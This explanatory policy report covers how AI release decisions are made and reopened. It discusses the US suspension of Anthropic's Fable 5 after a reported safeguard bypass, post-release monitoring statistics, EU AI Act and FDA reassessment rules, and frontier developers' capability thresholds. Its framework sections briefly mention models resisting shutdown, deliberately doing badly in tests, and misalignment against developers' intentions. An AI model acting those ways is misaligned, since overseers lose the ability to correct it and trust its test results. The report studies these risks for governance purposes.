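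Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different legal power to stop two models when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to give any foreign person access to them (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

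The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had got round Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, when several organisations spent thousands of hours attacking them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But if its account is right, the government helped test the safeguards before release and then acted on a single later finding, without any public rule for how serious a finding had to be to justify action.

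Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. S&P Global (2026) reports that the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls later told a congressional committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was necessary.

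On 26 June, the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while the limits on Fable 5 remained, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, DW reports, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had retrained the program that blocks dangerous requests. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the retrained program stopped the disputed technique in more than 99% of attempts, according to Techopedia.

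The repair and repeat test are sensible, but they cover only one technique. Even for that technique, if each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced the same kind of intervention before its launch. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a release. OpenAI complied on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

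OpenAI also had its own reasons for a gradual release. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but not produced a complete working attack on its own. The company acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. It used the preview partly to learn whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work.

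The administration cleared the model for a wide launch after more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and meetings with the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The delay was probably much less disruptive than the withdrawal of Fable 5, which Anthropic says was already available to hundreds of millions of people.

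The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional. The argument is convincing for those two releases, since both companies waited for the government's consent. But two cases are weak evidence of a system, and the government may have had good security reasons that it did not publish.

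The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it objects to an administration holding that power without supervision when it was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Officials have no share in a developer's profits, but they may still want to reward or punish a company. The think tank therefore wants Congress to require disclosure and to let companies challenge restrictions in court. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided the power is based in statute and the process is transparent and fair.

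The administration finished the voluntary framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But the government could publish who decides, what the possible outcomes are and how to appeal without revealing any questions.

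## Monitoring after release and reopening the decision

A release decision applies to one version of a system and a certain group of users, and is based on the evidence available that day. If any of these changes, the approval may no longer be justified, even if it was right at the time. An organisation that releases a system therefore has to keep measuring it, and should settle in advance which results or events would reopen the decision.

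### How a release decision goes out of date

Suppose the housing director approves the council's chatbot in January, when the team estimates that one answer in 100,000 costs a household its claim. Several changes could make that estimate wrong by the summer:

- changed inputs: benefit rates rise in April, so an answer that was correct in March is now wrong
- changed users: a charity starts sending the chatbot people who have just arrived in the country and have unusual cases
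- a model update: the supplier replaces the language model with a newer version
- new tools: the council lets the chatbot submit forms as well as explain them
- new misuse: fraudsters discover that the chatbot will coach them through a false claim

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses two statistical terms for such changes. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of people, as with the charity's clients. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between people's characteristics and the correct answer, as with the new benefit rates.

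Covariate shift can raise the error rate even though the chatbot works as before. Suppose the chatbot causes 0.5 lost claims per 100,000 answers to ordinary questions and 5.5 per 100,000 answers to unusual ones. If 10% of questions are unusual, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1 per 100,000. If the charity's clients raise that share to 40%, the rate becomes 2.5. The council could calculate the new rate from its old test results. It can't do this after the benefit rates change, because the answers its testers marked as correct are also out of date.

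A change to one system can also make another worse. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery. Another system monitors them on the ward afterwards and uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first system's supplier updates its model with data from more recent patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The unchanged ward system may then perform worse because its makers tested it with the old ratings. The council's checking program could fail in the same way if a new language model worded its answers differently.

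### What to measure

Lost claims are the harm that matters most to the council, but they are a poor early warning because the council expects only about three a month, and a family may not discover for weeks that its claim was lost.

The council can detect problems sooner by monitoring earlier steps in the chain. It estimated before release that one answer in 500 is seriously wrong and that the checking program stops nine in ten of these. At 10,000 answers a day, the program should stop about 18 a day. If that number rose to 36, staff would notice within a day or two, probably before any family had lost its claim. But the number would not rise if the program itself had an old copy of the rules and let the new errors through.

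Officers should therefore also check a random sample of the answers that residents receive. The expected rate of serious errors is about one in 5,000, so officers who check 200 answers a week would find one roughly every 25 weeks. A sample of that size would reveal a large failure but not a doubling of the error rate. Banerjee and Raju describe a newer method that combines many automatic judgements with a few human ones. It also limits false alarms during long-term monitoring, which is useful because someone who checks a threshold every day will eventually see a breach by chance.

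Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the results. A reassessment trigger is a measurement, event or date, fixed in advance, that reopens an earlier decision. The council might reassess its system when the estimated error rate exceeds 2 per 100,000, whenever the model or tools change, and every April, when benefit rates change. The UK Government advises teams to reassess risks "as required" and gives the example of updating a model whose drift they are monitoring. It leaves departments to set numerical limits, and without one a busy team can always decide that a reassessment is not required yet.

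### Updating the estimate

In this example, a serious error is a wrong answer that costs a household its claim. The council's release estimate is one serious error per 100,000 answers, and the council gives it the same weight as 100,000 answers of real use. Statisticians would call this a Gamma prior with shape 1, for the one error, and rate 100,000, for the answers. If errors occur independently at a steady rate, updating the estimate only takes addition:

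New estimate = (prior errors + new errors) / (prior answers + new answers)

In the first month, the system makes eight serious errors in 300,000 answers. The new estimate is (1 + 8) / (100,000 + 300,000), which is 9 in 400,000, or 2.25 per 100,000. This is above the trigger of 2, so the director has to reconsider the release.

The trigger of 2 serious errors per 100,000 answers leaves a small safety margin below the limit set by the council's acceptance criterion. At about 2.23 errors, the chance of at least one lost claim in a day reaches 20%. This raises the likelihood rating from 2 to 3 and the risk score from 10 to 15, which bars the system. The new estimate is above both the trigger and the limit, so the council would not release the same chatbot today.

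After the update, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 1.0 and 3.9 per 100,000, and a 59% probability that it is above 2. That is a good reason to investigate, but not proof that the chatbot has become worse.

A lower trigger would catch more real changes and cause more false alarms. In the first month, it takes eight errors to push the estimate above 2, but only six to push it above 1.5. The table shows how likely each trigger is to go off that month.

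| True rate per 100,000 answers | Trigger at 2 | Trigger at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as estimated at release) | 1.2% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 26% | 55% |
| 3 | 68% | 88% |

With the trigger at 2, the council would miss a doubling of the error rate about three times in four. The lower trigger seems better because a missed doubling means three more households lose their claims each month, while a false alarm takes up some staff time.

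A long record of good results can also make a change harder to detect. If the chatbot ran for a year at the original rate, the council would have 37 errors in 3.7 million answers, including the one from the release estimate. A month with eight errors would then raise the estimate only to 45 in 4 million, or 1.125 per 100,000. The estimate would rise above 2 per 100,000 only after 19 such months. The council can avoid this by never giving past evidence more weight than it would give to 100,000 answers. After a model update, it should start again with test results for the new version.

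### When residents report only some errors

The calculation so far assumes that the council hears about every lost claim. If residents report only a third of them, 300,000 answers produce as many reports as 100,000 would if everybody reported. The eight reports therefore count as eight errors in 100,000 answers, and the estimate becomes (1 + 8) / (100,000 + 100,000), or 4.5 per 100,000.

| | Errors | Answers | Estimate per 100,000 | Chance of a lost claim in a day | Risk score |
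|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 9.5% | 10 |
| After a month, all errors reported | 9 | 400,000 | 2.25 | 20.1% | 15 |
| After a month, a third reported | 9 | 200,000 | 4.5 | 36% | 15 |

Tripling the eight reports to 24 and putting that number into the original formula would be a mistake. The result, 6.25 per 100,000, would treat 16 errors that nobody has seen as being as certain as the eight reported ones.

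Missing reports are most harmful when the results look normal. If the true rate tripled to 3 per 100,000 and residents reported a third of the errors, the council would receive about three reports a month, the number it expected at release. Without a correction for missing reports, the chance of setting off the trigger at 2 would be only 1.2%.

The council could estimate what share of lost claims residents report by having officers review closed case files. Suppose the officers find 12 claims lost because of the chatbot, four of which residents had already reported. This suggests that residents report about a third of lost claims, so eight reports correspond to about 24 lost claims. The method assumes that the review is equally likely to find reported and unreported cases. If complaints leave a thicker file that officers spot more easily, the true number is higher than 24.

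### Who can restrict or withdraw the system

Once the trigger goes off, the council has options besides leaving the chatbot alone or switching it off. It could send eligibility questions to housing officers, or go back to the previous model if the supplier still offers it. At 2.25 lost claims per 100,000 answers, about five households would lose their claims during a three-week review if the chatbot ran as usual. A sensible default is therefore to take eligibility questions away from the chatbot immediately and have the director decide when to restore them.

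Somebody must have the authority to do this. The UK Government's toolkit gives an AI governance officer responsibility for oversight and senior leaders responsibility for risk appetite, but none of its role descriptions includes the power to switch a system off. The director who approved the chatbot may also be slow to admit that it has become unsafe. The council could let the officer who runs the monitoring restrict the chatbot without the director's agreement, and require that agreement only to restore it. The officer would need a deputy for weekends, when the chatbot still answers questions.

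The supplier can also withdraw the model, and in some cases a regulator can order the supplier to do so. Regulators in Europe and the United States have different rules for when a provider must reassess a system.

### Reassessment under the EU AI Act

If a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", the EU AI Act requires its provider to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. CERRE explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

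The new assessment often involves no outside body. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most systems on the Annex III list assess their own systems. Providers also don't have to repeat every test. CERRE points to EU product guidance under which tests remain valid for any aspect that the modification doesn't affect.

The definition of a substantial modification is clear in extreme cases. CERRE imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants, then starts using it to choose staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification, because it changes the purpose, the data and the functions. Routine retraining on the past year's applications, a lower cut-off for the shortlist or a newer language model from the vendor is harder to classify. Each could change who gets a job, and the retailer can lower the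 cut-off without changing any code.

A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the first assessment, so a broad assessment leaves more room for later updates. This is reasonable if the provider has tested the whole range of changes, but if it has only described them, the assessment permits versions that nobody has examined. Systems that continue to learn in use have a similar exemption for changes that the provider determined and documented at the start.

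These rules apply to changes in the system, so they don't clearly cover changes in the world around it. If the benefit rates rise and nobody updates the chatbot, its answers become wrong. For a high-risk system, the provider is supposed to catch this through its monitoring plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes that plan part of the system's technical documentation and gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

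Serious incidents have a separate reporting procedure under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a likely causal link with its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

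The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system that should help authorities see harmful patterns. But a pattern can consist of cases that are each too minor to report. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A family's loss of a few months' support because of an ordinary mistake may not qualify. Eight lost claims could therefore exceed the council's trigger without leading to a report, even if the chatbot were a high-risk system.

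The amended Act gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These companies report serious incidents to the office, which can restrict, withdraw or recall a system after notifying the national authority. If a company avoids a ruling by promising improvements, the office can reopen the case when the facts change materially, the company breaks its promise, or the information it gave turns out to be incomplete or misleading.

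New misuse can also make a system unlawful. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate sexual images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include correcting misuse that the provider observes or others report. A provider can therefore break the rule by ignoring a way around its filters discovered after release.

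Most of the other duties have not yet been tested in practice, because the amended Act postpones the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and August 2028 for products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology laws, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of the monitoring and incident duties for some products. But the rules for classifying products as high-risk don't apply until two years later, so it is doubtful that any provider has to comply yet.

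The Act applies to older systems only if their design changes significantly after the requirements take effect, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore avoid the requirements by leaving an old model unchanged, even if its users and data come to differ from those it was built for.

### Change control plans for medical devices

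The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to an AI medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the American surgeons' society SAGES, lists the parts of such a plan: a description of the permitted modifications, a protocol with acceptance criteria, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If a change falls within the plan and meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

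Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The developers also had to show that, for particular groups of patients, the update was not worse than the previous version by more than a set margin.

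The fixed overall targets prevent a slow decline over many updates, but a comparison with the previous version does not. If each update is allowed to reduce accuracy for a group of patients by one percentage point, five updates could reduce it by five points. A stricter plan would also compare every version with the original for each group.

The council could make a similar agreement with its supplier. If a new version of the language model passed a fresh set of 3,000 questions and did as well as the first version for people who write in poor English, the supplier could update the model without asking the director. Adding a new tool, such as one for submitting forms, would always need the director's approval.

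Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Devices without a plan may not need one if their makers seldom change the model, but any significant update could require a new submission.

A change control plan covers the manufacturer's intended changes, so it does not deal with unintended drift. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift. The older incident reporting system also applies. Babic and colleagues explain that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable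 risk of substantial harm.

| What happens | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA, AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| A change within the agreed plan | no new conformity assessment | no new submission |
| A significant change outside the plan | new conformity assessment, often by the provider itself | new submission to the FDA |
| Serious harm | report in 2 to 15 days, then investigation and correction | report in 5 or 30 days, possibly a recall |
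| Drift with no change to the system | the provider's monitoring plan, with no automatic new assessment | monitoring and incident reports, with no automatic new review |

The FDA's approach has a clear advantage for planned updates, because the agency sees the acceptance criteria before the manufacturer knows whether the new version will meet them. In Europe, many providers will write the plan and judge the result themselves. Neither system has a numerical trigger like the council's, which reopens the decision when the error rate rises for any reason.

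### What monitoring of medical devices has found

Medical devices offer the best evidence on how monitoring works in practice, because the FDA has authorised AI devices for three decades and publishes its incident reports and recalls. Two studies linked these records to lists of authorised devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used only American incident reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added safety notices from 18 European countries.

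| | Lin and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 691 | 903 |
| Devices with any incident report or safety notice | 36 (5.2%) | 77 (8.5%) |
| Recalled devices | 40 (5.8%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Recalled devices with no report or notice | 26 | 22 |

More than nine in ten devices had no reports. Some of these are probably safe and others may hardly be used, but a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety when at least half of the recalled devices had none either. The two samples overlap heavily, so the second study is only a partial check on the first.

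Incident reports seem to identify some of the devices with problems. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 38.9% of the devices with reported incidents, compared with 4.0% of the rest. This doesn't prove that the reports led to the recalls. A recall may prompt doctors to report problems, and manufacturers often issue European safety notices after deciding to correct a fault.

The reports lack much of the information an investigator would need. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found that every one lacked the event's location and 32% lacked its date. They also write that 73% didn't specify whether the reporter was a health professional, though their own counts give 65%. For medical devices in general, they found that 43% of reports lacked this information. In both reports categorized as deaths, the reporter did not attribute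 the death to the device.

More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Those devices may be worse than others, more widely used, or made by companies that report more conscientiously. Nobody can tell which, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

The form also suits broken hardware better than a model that has drifted. A scanner that stops working has plainly malfunctioned, but a model that slowly becomes less accurate for one group of patients may produce no single event that a doctor would recognise as a fault. Some reports also arrive late. *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics* cites an analysis of more than 4.4 million manufacturers' reports on all kinds of medical devices, which found that 71% of the reports met the 30-day deadline.

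Studies of patients could fill some of these gaps, but they are rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and three of those trials measured outcomes such as survival or serious illness. The researchers relied on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some studies that began after a device was on sale. They also note that the FDA does some monitoring it doesn't publish.

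Manufacturers do correct or withdraw devices after release. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of the 40 devices, three quarters of them for software problems. One program could open a different patient's images when a doctor compared scans, and its manufacturer recalled it six times. But an FDA recall can mean a repair as well as a removal, so it is unclear how many of these devices left the market. It is also unclear how often monitoring led to a recall, because the researchers recorded the reason for each recall but not how the fault was found.

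The recalls were also slow. Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, which suggests that changes in who uses a device and unexpected uses deserve as much attention as faulty code. After allowing for other factors, devices with a usage problem were recalled at 3.3 times the rate of those without one, but this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.97 to 10.7.

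The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 is a clearer case of a post-release finding reopening a decision. The model was back in use within three weeks, but that depended on one company controlling every copy and on a government willing to intervene without having published what would trigger an intervention.

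## Capability thresholds at frontier AI developers

The largest AI developers publish rules for when they will stop and reassess a model, and most of these rules concern what the model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers and identifies capability thresholds as a shared element. One such threshold is the ability to help somebody with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Once a model reaches this threshold, the developer is supposed to add specified safeguards, even if it considers an attack unlikely.

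### Why developers test for abilities

Before a release, developers can test a model's abilities much more easily than they can estimate the likelihood of harm. The harms that most concern them have also never happened, so they have no records to consult. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only dangers that people could not have created with the tools of 2021. OpenAI accepts that experience with earlier models helps with existing risks, but it may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred. It also now releases models more often and wants tests that can keep up, whereas expert elicitation takes weeks or months.

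A capability threshold doesn't account for who would misuse a model, how often, or how much harm they would do. Suppose two developers have models with the same hacking ability, which is above the threshold. One gives access to 1,000 security specialists, and the other to 100 million members of the public. In each group, one user in 100,000 attempts a serious attack each year, 5% of those attacks succeed, and each successful attack causes $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $5,000 a year for the first developer's model and $500 million a year for the second's.

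| | Specialists only | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Expected attackers a year | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Expected successful attacks a year | 0.0005 | 50 |
| Expected damage a year | $5,000 | $500 million |

The second release is 100,000 times as dangerous, although both models have crossed the same threshold. The real difference would probably be larger, since vetted specialists are less likely to be criminals and may use the model to repair flaws. A developer can use a threshold to decide when to assess the risk, but not as a substitute for the assessment.

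### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's current framework, version 2 from April 2025, begins by choosing which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if there is a plausible path to harm, OpenAI can measure the relevant ability, and the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. On a risk matrix, every danger in the framework would therefore be in the column for the worst harms.

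An accident that killed 500 people would not meet this definition, though OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms. In the newsletter article *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable risks. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of dangers it is still studying, such as a model that resists being shut down or deliberately does badly in tests, but these have no thresholds of their own.

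Three categories have thresholds, each at two levels:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws automatically | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
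| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer in 2024 | works as a superhuman AI researcher, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs security controls during development and, for weapons and cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development. The framework doesn't specify the safeguards for the Critical level, but it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has set a standard for them.

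For its Capabilities Report, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches that score may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI treats the results as a lower limit on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

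The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper tests, such as laboratory studies by outside experts. The group also considers how reliable the tests were, so it doesn't decide on scores alone. The same procedure applies to powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use and to major changes to an existing model's release, such as publishing its weights.

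When a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff prepare a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, match each one with safeguards, report how well these work and assess the remaining risk. They consider both malicious users and a misaligned model, which would do harm against its developers' intentions. To show that malicious users won't succeed, staff can argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. At this stage, it would therefore matter whether the model is released to 1,000 specialists or to 100 million members of the public.

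The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has not attached a probability to that phrase, so two careful groups could read the same report and disagree. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about version 2, criticizes the passages on safeguards for not specifying a level of assurance and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. Staff do have to choose a target for how well each safeguard should work, which helps, but targets for separate safeguards do not limit the total risk.

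OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the board doesn't have to approve each release, so it must learn of a dispute in time to intervene.

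OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This is partly reasonable, because strict limits on one model prevent less harm when criminals can use another. But small increases add up. If five developers in turn each raise the total risk by 5%, and each considers that too little to matter, the total rises by 28%. The framework does not set a number for what counts as a meaningful increase.

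### The unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI began to rewrite its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the framework dates from 2023. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to combine monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave as intended) across training and deployment.

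OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. Its 18 November article, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release, but is not a new edition of the framework. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it used version 2 when it placed its Astra model at that level on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The published framework therefore still has no general standard for safeguards at the Critical level.

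### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has moved further from fixed rules. Its earlier policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a third version, meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more open (Anthropic's announcement, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026).

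Under this policy, most reviews follow a schedule. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and the riskiest ones in internal use. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

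The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the board's members. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's leaders can use the clause on rivals without prior board approval.

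Each report must discuss the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Likelihood is therefore part of the policy, but it is often expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". Readers could attach very different numbers to these phrases, as with the intelligence analysts' "serious possibility".

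One capability threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns models that can automate AI research, because faster progress could bring every other danger sooner. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation.

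Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which means two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing each year and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected. OpenAI's Critical level for the same danger can require five times the pace of 2024, so a company could be past Anthropic's threshold and far short of OpenAI's.

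At each threshold, the policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, have AI check the logs for problems, and carry out ambitious security projects. The industry recommendation is stricter, calling for developers to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use the model, or stolen weights, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

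Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. If Anthropic clearly leads the industry in highly capable models, it promises to delay its work until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

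GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about these limits is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. It sees value in the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Outside review is compulsory when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it may publish its criticisms. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require an outside review of any report, though that review may be private.

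### Google DeepMind's policy

Since version 3.1 (April 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has had two kinds of threshold. A Critical Capability Level marks an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. The new Tracked Capability Levels are set lower. Reaching one triggers an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk, before the model reaches a critical level, according to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-funded groups.

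Adding the lower level is useful because a developer with only one threshold may do little until a test suggests the model has crossed it, and then have to build safeguards while a release is pending. Google DeepMind (2025) also added explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable, but has not set a general numerical limit for acceptable risk. An earlier edition, version 2.0 (February 2025), allowed general release of a model at a critical level only after a corporate governance body had found its safety case adequate.

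| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off a review | a new or changed release that might cross a threshold | three to six months since the last report, a much more capable release, or a riskier internal model | a tracked or critical capability level |
| Who decides | chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | a corporate governance body (2025 edition) |
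| What must follow | safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm, or a halt if there is no standard for a Critical model | a published risk analysis and the company's planned safeguards | assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk |

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines capability thresholds with estimates of likelihood and severity. The July 2025 code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign it must assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

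Measure 3.4 of the chapter requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. They may use words or numbers, and may present the estimates in a risk matrix. A matrix entry of "unlikely" and "high" would meet the requirement, so estimates made under the code can also have the problems of vague bands and ordinal scores.

Under Measure 4.1, the developer must then set acceptance criteria. For each of the four dangers, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must explain how it will use the tiers to determine whether each risk, and the total risk, is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it can continue to develop, sell or use the model only if these risks are acceptable. But the code lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

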